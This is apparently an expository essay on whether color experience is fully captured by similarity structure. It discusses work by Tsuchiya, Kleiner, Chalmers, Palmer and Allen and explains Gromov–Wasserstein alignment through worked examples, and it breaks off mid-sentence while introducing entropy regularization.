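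In *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis*, Tsuchiya, Bruza and colleagues (2025) make the more radical suggestion that some qualia have no definite quality until the person attends to them or reports them, so asking about such a quale partly determines what it is. They use the mathematics of quantum theory because it describes things that change when someone measures them. They do not claim that quantum processes in the brain produce consciousness, and say that everything in the brain could follow classical physics.

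They propose a test with a figure that seems to flip between two appearances, such as a drawing of a cube that can seem to face either way. If the figure looks different at time 1 and time 3, it must have changed between times 1 and 2 or between times 2 and 3. Writing p₁₂ for the probability that it looks different at times 1 and 2, and so on, this means that

p₁₃ ≤ p₁₂ + p₂₃.

If people's reports broke this rule, the figure might have had no definite appearance at some of those times, but researchers would first have to rule out other explanations, such as one report influencing the next. The paper's closest evidence for perception comes from judgments of whether faces looked trustworthy, dominant and intelligent, which broke a similar rule. The paper acknowledges that people may infer such traits instead of experiencing them directly, and it cites no such result for color.

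If their hypothesis is right about color, a dissimilarity matrix does not record relations that existed before people were asked about them. The matrix would still be a useful summary of how people respond in a particular experiment, but two people's matrices would be comparable only if both people were tested under the same conditions.

### From one person's colors to another's

The Yoneda lemma compares objects in the same category, but two people's experiences do not come already placed in a shared category. Suppose Ana and Ben both give exactly the ratings in the green, turquoise and blue table. To apply the lemma to Ana's green and Ben's green, we would need to know how different the two greens are, but nobody can have both experiences and compare them.

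Suppose we invent the missing values by setting the dissimilarity between one of Ana's colors and one of Ben's to the figure in the table plus a constant. If the constant is 0, Ana's green is 0 away from Ben's green, and the two are isomorphic. If the constant is 1, her green is 1 away from his green and 3 away from his turquoise, and none of her colors is isomorphic to any of his. Both versions satisfy the triangle inequality and contain exactly the ratings that Ana and Ben gave, so we cannot use the lemma to determine whether their greens are the same.

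Comparing them requires a map between their two categories. The strictest kind pairs each of Ana's colors with one of Ben's so that every dissimilarity stays the same. Their tables allow only one such map, because the three dissimilarities (2, 3 and 4) are all different. It pairs green with green, turquoise with turquoise and blue with blue, and we could find it even without the color names.

This would not work if all three colors were 5 apart, like the corners of Lyre's equilateral triangle. The profiles would be (0, 5, 5), (5, 0, 5) and (5, 5, 0), which differ only in the order of their entries. Without the color names to fix that order, each profile is just one 0 and two 5s. All six ways of pairing Ana's colors with Ben's would preserve every dissimilarity. The lemma still separates the three colors within Ana's table, but only because the rows are already labeled with their colors. It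 characterizes green by its relations to turquoise and blue, so those two colors must already be identified.

A researcher can therefore identify every color from unlabeled relations only if the structure has no such symmetries. The studies with 93 colors test whether human color space is irregular enough. Since real ratings never agree exactly, these studies look for the map that best preserves the dissimilarities.

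Even a unique map between Ana's ratings and Ben's relates only their reports of experience. Tsuchiya, Saigo and Phillips (2023), in *An adjunction hypothesis between qualia and reports*, link qualia to reports through an adjunction, a pair of functors in opposite directions that need not undo each other. Reports could then reflect experience systematically but incompletely, in which case two people could give matching reports and still differ in what the reports leave out.

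Tsuchiya and Saigo quote a critic who makes a related objection about an unfamiliar creature called Karl. Karl sees three shapes, and the first is more like the second than like the third. We can infer that he has three experiences related in the same way, but they might be of shades of red, shades of green or even smells. Tsuchiya and Saigo answer that three experiences are too few, and that a complete collection of relations would determine whether an experience is of red, green or the smell of fish.

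Adding more relations to Karl's structure reduces the number of human experiences that could fit it. But the answer works only if no two different sets of experiences can share a complete structure, which critics doubt. Karl's hues could be alien but spaced like ours. Comparing them with sounds and smells would help only if his other experiences were not alien in the same way.

Tsuchiya and Saigo also cite clinical evidence. Brain damage can remove all color from part of a person's visual field, but they know of no patient who lost only the experience of red. By contrast, people often forget a single word or concept. Tsuchiya and Saigo suggest that color experiences cannot arise without the whole set of relations. A simpler explanation is that the same brain cells contribute to many colors, so damage to those cells affects all of those colors. Either way, the evidence concerns what color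 experiences depend on and leaves open whether there is more to them than their relations.

Tsuchiya and Saigo describe their approach as neutral about what ultimately exists, which makes similarity ratings a way of studying experience. But they also suggest that the essence of color experiences lies in their relations to other colors. This is a form of structuralism, and the Yoneda lemma does not prove it, because the lemma can show what follows if qualia are objects in a category, but not that qualia have no features besides their arrows.

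Hendren and colleagues, who support a theory that explains experiences by their internal structure, accept similarity ratings as a method but deny that relations fully account for experience. They say that identical experiences must have matching relations, but that a match is not direct evidence that two experiences are identical. They also think that a purely relational account faces Newman's objection, which Kleiner (2024), in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, treats as a problem for the field. If we claim only that some relations with a certain pattern exist, almost any collection with enough members satisfies the claim, because we can define relations on its members to fit the pattern.

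A supporter of the paradigm can reply that the relevant relations are the similarities a person feels between their own experiences. This excludes arbitrary relations, but it relies on felt similarity, which is itself part of experience. To apply this reply to a language model, a researcher would first have to show that the model's dissimilarities are felt.

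## Structure as a constraint: mathematical models of experience

Similarity structure can be useful to science even if there is more to an experience than its relations to other experiences. Someone who thinks red has a quality of its own can still agree that red looks more like orange than like green, and expect a theory of color experience to account for this. On this weaker view, structure limits which theories can be right but leaves open what else an experience contains.

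Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, apply this idea to brain activity. A neural correlate of an experience is a brain state that is just enough to produce it. Many other brain events reliably accompany an experience without being its basis, because they come slightly before or after it, share a cause with it, or are side effects of it. Fink, Kob and Lyre propose a test to exclude these merely statistical correlates. Brain activity passes only if it preserves the similarities among the experiences it is supposed to underlie. They are sympathetic to Lyre's stronger thesis that an experience is nothing more than its place in a structure, but the test does not depend on it.

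### Excluding a candidate

Suppose a brain area responds to single-wavelength lights, and its activity differs more between two lights when their wavelengths are further apart. The figures below are invented.

| Pair of lights | Rated dissimilarity | Difference in brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Violet and red | 3 | 230 |
| Violet and green | 5 | 110 |
| Green and red | 6 | 120 |

Activity in this area is an excellent statistical correlate of color experience. Each light produces its own pattern, so a researcher could tell from a scan which color the person was seeing. Of the three pairs, violet and red look the most alike, but they produce the most different patterns. The area therefore fails the test, and the researcher should look elsewhere for the basis of color experience. Fink and colleagues illustrate their constraint with Brouwer and Heeger's imaging study of color.

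The constraint also changes how researchers should run experiments. If we can identify an experience only by its relations to others, we cannot search for the neural correlate of a single shade of red. We first have to map all the colors a person can experience, then look for a neural system whose states have the same structure. Fink and colleagues want researchers to do this for each person before pooling results, because people differ in their eyes and brains. By this standard, averaging color ratings over a large group is risky unless we already know that the individual structures are similar.

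### Which assumptions are optional

This proposal is part of what Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, calls a structural turn. Most research has described experience in words or with simple classifications, such as whether a person consciously saw a stimulus. Researchers in many fields are starting to use mathematical spaces instead.

Kleiner expects this to produce better theories. He counts at least 39 theories of consciousness, most of which aim only to separate what is conscious from what is not. Such a theory is easy to invent, since a theorist only has to pick a property of brain activity and declare that activity with this property is conscious. A theory that specifies a space of experiences has to get many relations between them right, which gives experimenters more to test. Kleiner knows of only two theories that define such spaces, and neither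 has yet been connected to the spaces that psychologists measure.

He also hopes that structure will make reports more informative. The word "red" gives little information about which shade a person sees, but a few well-chosen comparisons might locate that shade on a map of color space.

Kleiner thinks that this approach does not require physicalism, the view that everything is physical, although many of his colleagues assume it does. Mathematics is a way of describing experience, and dualists, who think that experience is something in addition to the physical, can use it too.

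Kleiner also treats the assumption that structure individuates experiences as optional. He calls an approach structural if it uses mathematical structure, and structuralist if it also claims that each element has a unique place in that structure. The second claim fails for symmetrical structures such as Lyre's equilateral triangle. Most of the spaces used in science also have symmetries, so a researcher can use them without being a structuralist.

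This definition captures only part of what philosophers disagree about. Three people of different heights each have a unique place in the order from shortest to tallest, but each also has properties beyond that place. Similarly, someone who believes in intrinsic qualities can accept that a color's relations identify it while denying that they make it what it is. Kleiner suggests that intrinsic properties would show up as symmetries in the structure, but the height example shows that they need not.

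He disagrees most strongly with Fink and colleagues' assumption that a structure-preserving mapping connects experience with the brain. We can test such a mapping only if we know the structure on both sides, because if we know only one, we can define the other to fit. In the example above, someone could rescue the failed brain area by defining patterns from opposite ends of the spectrum as close together.

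Kleiner also argues that these mappings cannot explain why experiences have the relations they do, or how those relations would change if the brain were different, because the mappings only pair items whose relations are already given. He compares the brain with a computer game, whose code determines the scene on the screen although nothing in the code is arranged like the scene. If the brain determines color experience in a similar way, the constraint could exclude the true basis of color experience along with the false candidates.

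The assumption matters for theories as well as brain areas. Integrated information theory calculates a structure from how a system's parts affect one another, and identifies the system's experience with that structure. Kleiner points out that this calculation is not a structure-preserving mapping, so the theory is false if such a mapping must connect experience and the brain. He thinks researchers need a good argument for the assumption before using it to reject a theory.

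### When a structure belongs to experience

To apply the constraint, researchers need to know the structure of experience. Kleiner thinks existing quality spaces mix structure from experience with structure from laboratory procedure or mathematical convenience. Clark's method, for example, starts from judgments about which colors look more alike. Multidimensional scaling then places the colors in a continuous space, adding precise distances and infinitely many points that nobody has tested. In Rosenthal's method, the number of just noticeable steps between two stimuli depends on which stimuli the experimenter treats as neighbors. Rosenthal told Kleiner that there is a single correct physical answer, but Kleiner doubts that a laboratory could use it.

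In *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, Kleiner and Tim Ludwig look for a general rule. They find that researchers usually accept a structure if it meets two conditions. Its elements must correspond to qualities or other aspects of experience, and it must satisfy the axioms that define that kind of structure. The axioms for distance, for example, require that only identical points are 0 apart, the distance is the same in both directions, and the triangle inequality holds.

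These conditions are too easy to satisfy. In the invented four-color table from the first section, red and blue are 3 apart, as are yellow and green. If we multiply each dissimilarity by the total number of letters in the two English color names, red and blue become 3 × 7 = 21 apart, and yellow and green 3 × 11 = 33. The new table still satisfies all the axioms for distance, so by the usual standard it is a structure of color experience, even though it depends on English spelling. Kleiner and Ludwig call this the problem of arbitrary redefinition. Multiplying every distance by 10 raises the same problem.

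The conditions also allow structures that contradict each other. A topology is a choice of which subsets of a collection count as special, subject to a few rules about combining them. We could choose all 16 subsets of the four colors, which makes the topology discrete. Or we could choose only the empty set, red with yellow, green with blue, and all four colors, which makes it non-discrete. Both choices obey the rules, but the colors cannot have a single topology that is both.

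We could carry out both constructions without asking how colors look. Kleiner and Ludwig count this as a third problem. They keep the usual conditions as necessary, but also require that something in experience correspond to each relation in the structure.

To test for this, they consider variations, which are changes from one experience to another. For each relation, there must be an aspect of experience that changes when a variation breaks the relation and stays the same when a variation preserves it. This must hold for every variation in the set of experiences under study.

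Their main example is color similarity. Suppose a woman sees an orange chip with a blue chip to its left and a red chip to its right. Besides the three colors, she experiences the left chip as less similar to orange than the right one. The proposed structure is an ordering of colors by how similar they look to orange. Several variations are possible:

- If the blue and red chips change places, the color on the left is no longer the less similar one. The relation fails, and her experience of it disappears too.
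- If green replaces blue and yellow replaces red, the left chip still looks less similar to orange. Both the relation and the experience remain.
- If someone covers the left chip, there is no longer a pair to compare, so both disappear.

Any change that removes the relation also removes the experience, and vice versa, so the ordering qualifies as a structure of experience. This is nearly guaranteed, because Kleiner and Ludwig define the ordering by how similar the colors look. The more substantial question is whether people experience the similarity itself, in addition to the colors. The ordering must also be transitive, meaning that if blue looks less similar to orange than green does, and green looks less similar to orange than yellow does, then blue looks less similar to orange than yellow does. Kleiner and Ludwig assume this for the example, but say that only experiments can establish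 it.

The criterion prevents arbitrary redefinition of the distances because each new set must have its own counterpart in experience. It also prevents two incompatible structures from relying on the same aspect of experience. Some rearrangement would preserve one structure and break the other, so the aspect would have to both change and stay the same.

Numerical distances meet the criterion less easily than orderings do. Kleiner says we experience one color as more similar to a reference than another is, but do not experience colors as a certain number of steps apart. In the spelling example, whichever of the four colors we start from, the other three come in the same order of similarity in both tables. To choose between the tables, we would have to compare pairs with no color in common, such as red and blue with yellow and green. If people cannot experience how those differences compare,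 some of the information in a dissimilarity matrix comes from the rating scale.

### A model based on symmetry

Oizumi, Lim and Kanai (2026), in *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, propose a specific structure and try to explain where it comes from. Their working hypothesis is that the geometry of experience mirrors the geometry of brain activity, an assumption that Kleiner criticizes. They then argue that symmetry organizes the brain activity.

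A symmetry group is a set of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as all the ways of sliding a picture across a screen. Suppose the brain encodes a picture *x* as a pattern of activity *f*(*x*), and *g* slides the picture to the right. The encoding is equivariant if

f(g · x) = ρ(g) · f(x),

where ρ(*g*) is the corresponding change in the activity. In other words, sliding the picture and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then shifting the activity.

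For color, the group consists of rotations of the hue circle. Suppose a neural state represents a hue of 30 degrees, a saturation of 0.5 and a lightness of 0.7. A rotation of 90 degrees takes it to a hue of 120 degrees with the same saturation and lightness. The states we can reach by rotation form a circle, called the orbit of the first state. Every other combination of saturation and lightness has its own orbit. If we treat each orbit as a single point, we get the quotient space, which here has one dimension for saturation and one for lightness. The principal bundle is the arrangement of orbits over this space.

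In the model, a position on an orbit is called an attribute and a point in the quotient space is called a signature. Hue is therefore an attribute, while saturation and lightness make up the signature. When someone sees a cat, its location is an attribute and the fact that it is a cat is a signature. Different senses have different groups. The group for hue is a circle and the group for musical pitch is a line, and Oizumi and his co-authors think this difference helps explain why seeing and hearing feel so different.

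They predict that people share the structure of attributes, because the group determines the shape of an orbit. Any two people whose brains are equivariant under hue rotation should have a circle of hues. But relations among signatures depend on learning and can differ from person to person. One person might find the letter W more similar to M, while another finds it more similar to V.

In the basic version of the model, two orbits count as the same if one can be smoothly stretched into the other. Two people could therefore both have a hue circle even if greens took up half of it for one of them and a tenth for the other. Under stricter assumptions about the brain, the distances match too, up to a uniform distortion.

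This looseness lets the model allow for the lopsidedness of human color space. Rotating the hues moves states around a circle but does not have to preserve how different they look, so it need not be an automorphism of the similarity structure. Oizumi and colleagues also treat exact equivariance as an idealization that real brains only approximate. Gray is harder to accommodate, because the mathematics requires every rotation except the trivial one to move every state, while gray has no hue and stays where it is. The circles shrink to a point at gray, and the model strictly applies only to the colors around it.

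To test the model, Oizumi and colleagues would compare two people's whole structures and then examine the parts in two stages, starting with attributes. For color, they could measure dissimilarities among hues at a fixed saturation and lightness, then check whether the hues form a loop. Persistent homology checks for a loop by linking points closer than some threshold and raising the threshold to see how long a hole in the middle persists. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment, which finds the best correspondence between two sets from the distances within each, could then compare the finer details.

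In the second stage, the researchers would hold hue fixed and compare the arrangement of saturations and lightnesses. They could use the same alignment method or representational similarity analysis (RSA), which assumes that the same labels correspond and correlates the two dissimilarity matrices. The model does not predict whether these arrangements will match, so this stage only measures how similar they are.

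The paper presents no data, and only results from the first stage could count against the model. Even a failure there could be interpreted in different ways, because the prediction covers only people with comparable senses and brains that are close enough to equivariant. A match in the second stage would not count against the model either. Oizumi and colleagues suggest that a common language may lead people to similar signatures, and that the many symmetries a brain has to represent may leave little room for signatures to vary. The model would be easier to test if they specified in advance how much variation to expect in each stage.

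### How much the constraint decides

A skeptic could object that a shared structure does little to settle whether a system is conscious. Many systems could have the same similarity structure as color experience, including some unrelated to color experience, and none of the proposals above identifies what else a system needs in order to be conscious. Oizumi and colleagues intend their model only for systems that we already have reason to think are conscious. They do not claim that equivariance makes a system conscious, or that consciousness requires it.

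In *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*, Fink defends such constraints on the grounds that correlation alone rules out even fewer candidates. Almost any two variables correlate to some degree in a finite data set, and even a perfect correlation between brain and experience would be compatible with nearly every theory of how the two are connected. A further requirement is therefore useful even if it rules out only some candidates. Fink also wants researchers to use neural data to predict what an experience will be like. For example, after matching brain activity to ratings for eight hues, a researcher could record the activity for a ninth, predict which of the eight that hue will look most similar to, and then ask the person.

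Counting the possible rankings supports this reply. Four colors make six pairs, which can be ranked by dissimilarity in 720 ways if there are no ties. Eight colors make 28 pairs, with about 3 × 10²⁹ possible rankings. Brain activity unrelated to color experience would almost never produce the right ranking by luck.

But the serious candidates are usually connected with color. Several stages of visual processing respond to the same light, so their structures may resemble one another and the structure of experience. The constraint excludes activity unrelated to color much better than it distinguishes between neighboring stages. Fink himself warns that a merely statistical correlate may happen to have features similar to those of the experience it accompanies.

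The constraint also works only if researchers measure the structure of experience independently of the structure they compare it with. They can do this for people, who have experiences and can describe them. For a language model, researchers have its ratings and internal distances, but no agreed evidence that either reflects an experience. If they assume that the model's experiences are structured like its ratings or its internal distances, the assumption guarantees a match, so the comparison tests nothing.

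## The view that quality goes beyond structure

Opponents of strong structuralism deny that an experience consists only of its relations of similarity to other experiences. They think that even a complete and accurate table of how similar a woman's color experiences are to one another would leave out what the colors look like to her.

### Relations need something to relate

The simplest argument for this view goes as follows:

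1. Relations hold between things, so a pattern of similarities requires experiences that are similar or different.
2. The same pattern could hold among experiences with other qualities.
3. A description of the pattern therefore leaves open which qualities a person experiences.
4. Someone who sees red has an experience with a definite quality.
5. So there is more to her experience than the pattern.

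The first premise gives the opponents little support. Chess needs physical pieces, but a bottle cap can replace a lost knight if the players move it like a knight, because the material makes no difference to the game. A structuralist can likewise say that something in the brain must occupy red's place in the structure, but that only the place matters to the experience. The argument therefore depends on the second premise.

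In *Phenomenal Structuralism*, Chalmers (2012) supports that premise with a simplified model in which experience consists only of colors spread over a flat visual field. Two numbers give a location in the field, and three more give the color there on red–green, yellow–blue and brightness axes. Each number belongs to A, the set of numbers between −1 and 1. A person's whole experience at a moment is then a function from A² to A³, which assigns three color numbers to each location.

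We still need to know what the numbers stand for. If we say only that they measure dimensions of experience, the same function might describe sounds spread over a field. If we add that three of them measure color, the numbers (1, 0, 1) could still describe either a pure red or a pure blue, depending on whether the first axis measures redness or blueness. We could specify what each axis measures, but Chalmers doubts that a description using the notion of experienced redness is still structural.

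A structuralist can answer that the axes differ in structure too, since human color space is lopsided. Chalmers replies with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Chalmers thinks Mary could learn every mathematical fact about the experience of someone looking at roses, including how lopsided the color space is, and still not know what it is like to see roses.

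According to Chalmers, the most consistent structuralist response is that structure fully determines experience. On this view, seeing and hearing differ only in structure, so no arrangement of sounds could have the full structure of vision. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who tried in the 1920s to describe experiences entirely by their similarities to one another, would probably have dismissed Mary's supposed discovery as meaningless. A structuralist could also say that when Mary leaves the room, she gains the ability to recognize and imagine red but learns no new fact. Many people find it hard to believe, however, that Mary learns nothing about red when she first sees it.

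### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we can know the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions, but not its intrinsic character. Max Newman compared this with what a blind man could learn about a picture. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that if Russell were right we would know almost nothing about the world:

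1. If we know only structure, all we can say is that some relation arranges the things in the world in a certain pattern.
2. In Russell's logic, any collection of pairs counts as a relation.
3. If there are the right number of things, we can always choose pairs that produce the pattern.
4. So the claim tells us only how many things there are.

For example, we can give a spoon, a sneeze, a waltz and the Moon the structure of the invented four-color table in the first section. The spoon takes the place of red, the sneeze yellow, the waltz green and the Moon blue. We then define the distance between any two of them as the number in the table for the corresponding colors, so the spoon is 4 from the sneeze and 5 from the waltz. If we claim only that some relation with this structure holds among four things, the claim is as true of these four as of the colors.

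The objection applies equally to claims about the structure of experience. Kleiner reports that the philosophers William Seager and Godehard Brüntrup conclude from it that consciousness must have intrinsic qualities.

An obvious objection is that the distances between the spoon and the other things are made up. Newman considered excluding such "fictitious" relations, whose only property is that they hold between certain things. He imagines four events named *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, and a pattern that connects *a* to each of the others but does not connect the others to one another. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces this pattern, because *a* is a Latin letter and the rest are Greek. This relation is trivial, but it is not fictitious, because it is more than a list of pairs. Newman thought we could not exclude trivial relations either, because we cannot judge a relation's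 importance if we know only which things it connects.

In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis defends Russell by arguing that Newman has not shown structural claims to be uninformative, and that such claims may be the most we can hope for. This is more plausible for the physical world than for experience, because people seem to know more about their experiences than how many there are and how they are arranged.

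A better reply for structuralists about color, already suggested for the qualia structure paradigm, is that they mean only felt similarity. This rules out arbitrary relations, such as one that places a spoon 4 units from a sneeze, because nobody feels them. A claim about the structure of color experience can then be false even if the number of colors is right.

Newman thought Russell needed a similar restriction. To say anything substantial about the unperceived world, Russell would have to allow that we directly know what one relation is, such as closeness in space and time. But Newman warned that this would weaken the theory, because if we directly know one thing that is not structural, we might know others too.

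Felt similarity brings in an unstructured element, because we can list every pair of colors that feel alike without saying what it is for two colors to feel alike. So structuralists who use this reply can't also claim that mathematics alone captures everything about experience. But they concede only one unstructured relation, shared by all the colors, while their opponents think each color has its own quality. A strong structuralist can treat felt similarity as basic and still hold that red and green differ only in their places in the pattern of similarities.

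Kleiner tries to solve Newman's problem without naming felt similarity. He uses the criterion he developed with Tim Ludwig, which excludes the distances between the spoon and the other things because no aspect of experience varies with them. Kleiner presents this as a challenge to Chalmers's view that logic alone cannot solve the problem. But the criterion still relies on the non-structural notion of an aspect of experience. Chalmers would instead restrict structural claims to natural relations or dimensions. Kleiner objects that we might need non-structural language to say which relations are natural.

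Kleiner's solution also restricts lopsided structures, whose only automorphism leaves everything in place. He argues that no single relation can meet the criterion if it is lopsided. Strong structuralists want color experience to be lopsided, and Kleiner allows this only if they combine several relations that each have other automorphisms. His argument may be too strict. An ordering of a few colors by their similarity to orange is lopsided if there are no ties, yet Kleiner and Ludwig's main example of a structure of experience is an ordering of this kind.

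### Palmer's isomorphism constraint

Even if color experiences have qualities of their own, we might hope to discover them by testing people thoroughly enough. In 1999 Stephen Palmer argued that behavioral tests cannot do this. His "isomorphism constraint" is the claim that behavior can reveal color experience only up to isomorphism, a one-to-one pairing that keeps all the relations the same. We can set out the reasoning this way:

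1. When people name, match, sort or rate colors, their answers depend on how their experiences relate to one another and to the things that cause them.
2. If two people's experiences are isomorphic, and the paired experiences have the same causes, both people will give the same answers.
3. Isomorphic sets of experiences can have different qualities.
4. So behavior can show how a person's color experiences are related, but not which qualities they have.

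The asymmetry of human color space does not refute this argument. *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion* (Sundström, 2002) notes that people who doubt inversion often appeal to such asymmetries. These may prevent human colors from being swapped with one another, but a person could have entirely different color qualities. If those qualities were spaced exactly like ours, they would produce the same ratings.

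*Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), a commentary on Palmer's paper, accepts that the constraint is plausible but denies that it is a problem for functionalists, who argue for the same limits. They would not expect behavior to reveal a quality beyond a state's causal role. The commentary adds that the nature of color experience also depends on relations to things outside color space. For example, red might feel warm or exciting. Such relations leave fewer alien sets of qualities that could match ours in structure, but the constraint also applies to this larger structure.

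Harrison (1999) argues against the third premise in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*. He argues that two sets of experiences with different qualities and the same relations are not even logically possible, because nobody can coherently specify such a case. Such a case is hard to describe because if Ana's experiences differed in quality from Ben's but had all the same relations, every public description of hers would also fit his.

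Suppose a woman wakes up to find that everything has a color she has never seen before, but the new colors are related to each other just as the old ones were. She remembers the old colors, so she could tell us that something had changed. Her old and new experiences seem to differ only in quality.

Harrison's side can reply that the woman is comparing the new colors with the ones she remembers, so her old and new experiences are related. Nobody can compare Ana's colors with Ben's in this way. The disagreement is about whether two experiences can differ in quality when no one could ever compare them. Palmer thought that experiments on one person, using biological interventions, were the most promising way to make progress on consciousness. But he concluded that objective knowledge of another person's experience appears impossible.

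### Allen on inferring shared experience from shared structure

Tsuchiya, Oizumi and their colleagues compared color similarity judgments across people, and *New Scientist* called the result the strongest evidence yet that people share the same experiences of color. Allen rejects this interpretation in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. He describes the hypothesis behind the research as the claim that two people's experiences are identical if they have the same overall structure and different if they don't.

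The article's summary gives a holistic reason for doubting the first part. If two people see red differently, they also see every other color differently, even if their color experiences have the same structure. One way to understand this is that a relation to turquoise is a relation to a particular color. Suppose Ana's turquoise and Ben's turquoise have different qualities. Ana's green is then similar to one quality and Ben's green to another, even if both of them rate green and turquoise as 2 apart. Matching ratings would show that their experiences have the same structure, but not that their colors have the same qualities.

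Strong structuralists can accept this holism, because they also think a color depends on its relations to other colors. They would reject the assumption that Ana and Ben could see red differently while their experiences have the same structure. The holistic point therefore refutes them only if another argument, such as the one about Mary, shows that quality can vary while structure stays the same. Allen also notes that language models can produce color similarities matching those of typical perceivers, but says it does not follow that the models consciously experience color.

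Allen's own theory of color does not make quality private. *Colour Physicalism, Naïve Realism, and the Argument from Structure* defends naive realism about color, the view that colors are mind-independent properties of the surfaces of things. In a discussion of *Colour and the Problem of Consciousness*, Allen says that explaining what color experience is like also requires naive realism about perception, which usually holds that the things we perceive help make our experiences what they are. Two people looking at a tomato might then have the same experience because they both see its red. If so, we could believe that people share color experiences without inferring it from their similarity ratings.

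### Unstructured but knowable

Chalmers rejects the conclusion, easily drawn from Palmer's argument, that nobody can know about qualities that go beyond structure. We learn about physical things through their relations, so any properties they have beyond their structure may be hidden from us. But people who see red can plausibly know what it is like and think about it. Chalmers therefore sees less reason to say that the qualities of experience exist but are unknowable than to say this about physical properties beyond structure.

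These qualities are harder to compare and communicate. Whether someone understands experienced redness depends on her own history, and she cannot be certain that other people mean the same thing by it. Chalmers therefore thinks the core of a science of consciousness should focus on structure, which Mary could understand from inside her room. Human scientists are in a similar position to Mary when they study senses that only other animals have. But Chalmers thinks science can still address the qualities themselves, for example by developing theories about which brain activity goes with experienced redness.

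## How Gromov–Wasserstein alignment matches two similarity structures

To compare two people's color structures, a researcher has to decide which of one person's colors to compare with which of the other's. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the usual method in neuroscience, pairs the colors produced by the same stimulus. The researcher lists the dissimilarities from each person's matrix in the same order, so that red–green in one list lines up with red–green in the other, and correlates the two lists. The correlation is 1 if one list is a stretched or shifted copy of the other, and close to 0 if the lists are unrelated.

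Researchers can use RSA to compare two brains without knowing which neurons correspond, and to compare brains with behavior or computer models. But lining up the lists by stimulus assumes that one person's experience of a red patch corresponds to the other person's. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, object that nothing guarantees this. The assumption is false if one person's spectrum is inverted relative to the other's, so researchers cannot use RSA to look for an inverted spectrum.

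In the earlier example, Ana rated green and turquoise as 2 apart, turquoise and blue as 3, and green and blue as 4. Suppose Cara rates the same pairs as 3, 2 and 4. The correlation between the two lists is 0.5, which looks like modest agreement. But Cara's ratings are exactly Ana's with green and blue swapped. RSA doesn't detect this because it always matches Ana's green with Cara's green. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment treats the correspondence between their colors as unknown and searches for the one that best preserves the dissimilarities. Researchers call this unsupervised alignment because the search uses no labels.

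### The cost of a matching

The method comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from one set of places to another as cheaply as possible. *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (Soh, 2026) explains that the ordinary version requires a cost for moving goods from each source to each destination. No such figure exists for Ana's green and Ben's green. The Gromov–Wasserstein version, which Facundo Mémoli proposed in 2011, needs only the distances between items within each set.

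Imagine a pile of sand with a total weight of 1, divided equally among Ana's colors. A transport plan, Γ, specifies how much sand to move from each of her colors to each of Ben's, so that his colors also end up with equal shares. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance (GWD) is the cost of the cheapest plan:

GWD = min over Γ of Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ, summed over all i, j, k and l.

Here *i* and *j* are any two of Ana's colors, and *k* and *l* are any two of Ben's.

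- Dᵢⱼ is how different *i* and *j* are for Ana, and D′ₖₗ is how different *k* and *l* are for Ben.
- (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² is the mismatch between those two dissimilarities. Squaring it makes large mismatches count for more.
- Γᵢₖ is the amount of sand that goes from *i* to *k*, and Γⱼₗ is the amount that goes from *j* to *l*. Multiplying by both means that a mismatch counts only if the plan sends *i* to *k* and *j* to *l*.

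The cost of a plan is the sum of these terms, of which there are about 75 million for 93 colors.

Ana's and Ben's ratings were identical, with distances of 2, 3 and 4. Each of their three colors has a weight of 1/3. If the plan matches every color to the same color, every mismatch is 0, and so is the weighted sum. If the plan instead swaps green and blue, Ana's green–turquoise distance of 2 is compared with Ben's blue–turquoise distance of 3, and her turquoise–blue distance of 3 with his turquoise–green distance of 2. Both mismatches are 1. The green–blue distance is 4 for both of them, so its mismatch is still 0. Each pair appears twice in the sum, because *i* and *j* can come in either order, and each term has a weight of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The weighted sum is therefore 4 × 1/9 = 4/9.

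There are six one-to-one matchings altogether. The middle column gives the mismatches, before squaring, for Ana's green–turquoise, turquoise–blue and green–blue pairs.

| Where Ana's green, turquoise and blue go | Mismatches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Green, turquoise, blue | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Blue, turquoise, green | 1, 1, 0 | 4/9 |
| Turquoise, green, blue | 0, 1, 1 | 4/9 |
| Turquoise, blue, green | 1, 1, 2 | 4/3 |
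| Blue, green, turquoise | 2, 1, 1 | 4/3 |
| Green, blue, turquoise | 2, 0, 2 | 16/9 |

Only the correct matching has a mismatch of 0. If we change the shortest side from 2 to 3 for both people, the sides are 3, 3 and 4. Exchanging green and blue now leaves every distance the same, so that matching also has a mismatch of 0. The method can't distinguish it from the correct matching, so it couldn't detect whether Ben's green and blue experiences were exchanged.

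If we consider only one-to-one matchings, rearranging Ben's colors changes the order of his ratings but not their average or spread. The matching with the smallest mismatch between the two lists of ratings is therefore the one with the highest correlation. RSA calculates this correlation for a single matching fixed in advance, whereas alignment searches for the matching that maximizes it.

### Searching for the cheapest plan

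Three colors have six one-to-one matchings, but 93 colors have about 10¹⁴⁴, far too many to check. Soh proves that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time as the number of items grows. The proof starts from a well-known hard problem, which is to decide whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Soh constructs one set of distances from the network and another from a ring, so that the best alignment of the two shows whether such a trip exists.

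Computers therefore start with some plan and improve it step by step, which can leave them stuck. Suppose a computer has reached the plan that swaps Ana's green and blue in the 2, 3, 4 example, at a cost of 4/9. The correct plan costs 0, but the computer can reach it only by moving sand gradually. Halfway there, Ana's green is split evenly between Ben's green and his blue. Sand from a single color now lands on two colors that are 4 apart, and the cost has risen to 34/9. Every small change to the swapped plan raises the cost, so the computer stops at that plan, which is called a local minimum.

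Entropy regularization makes the search easier. The computer minimizes

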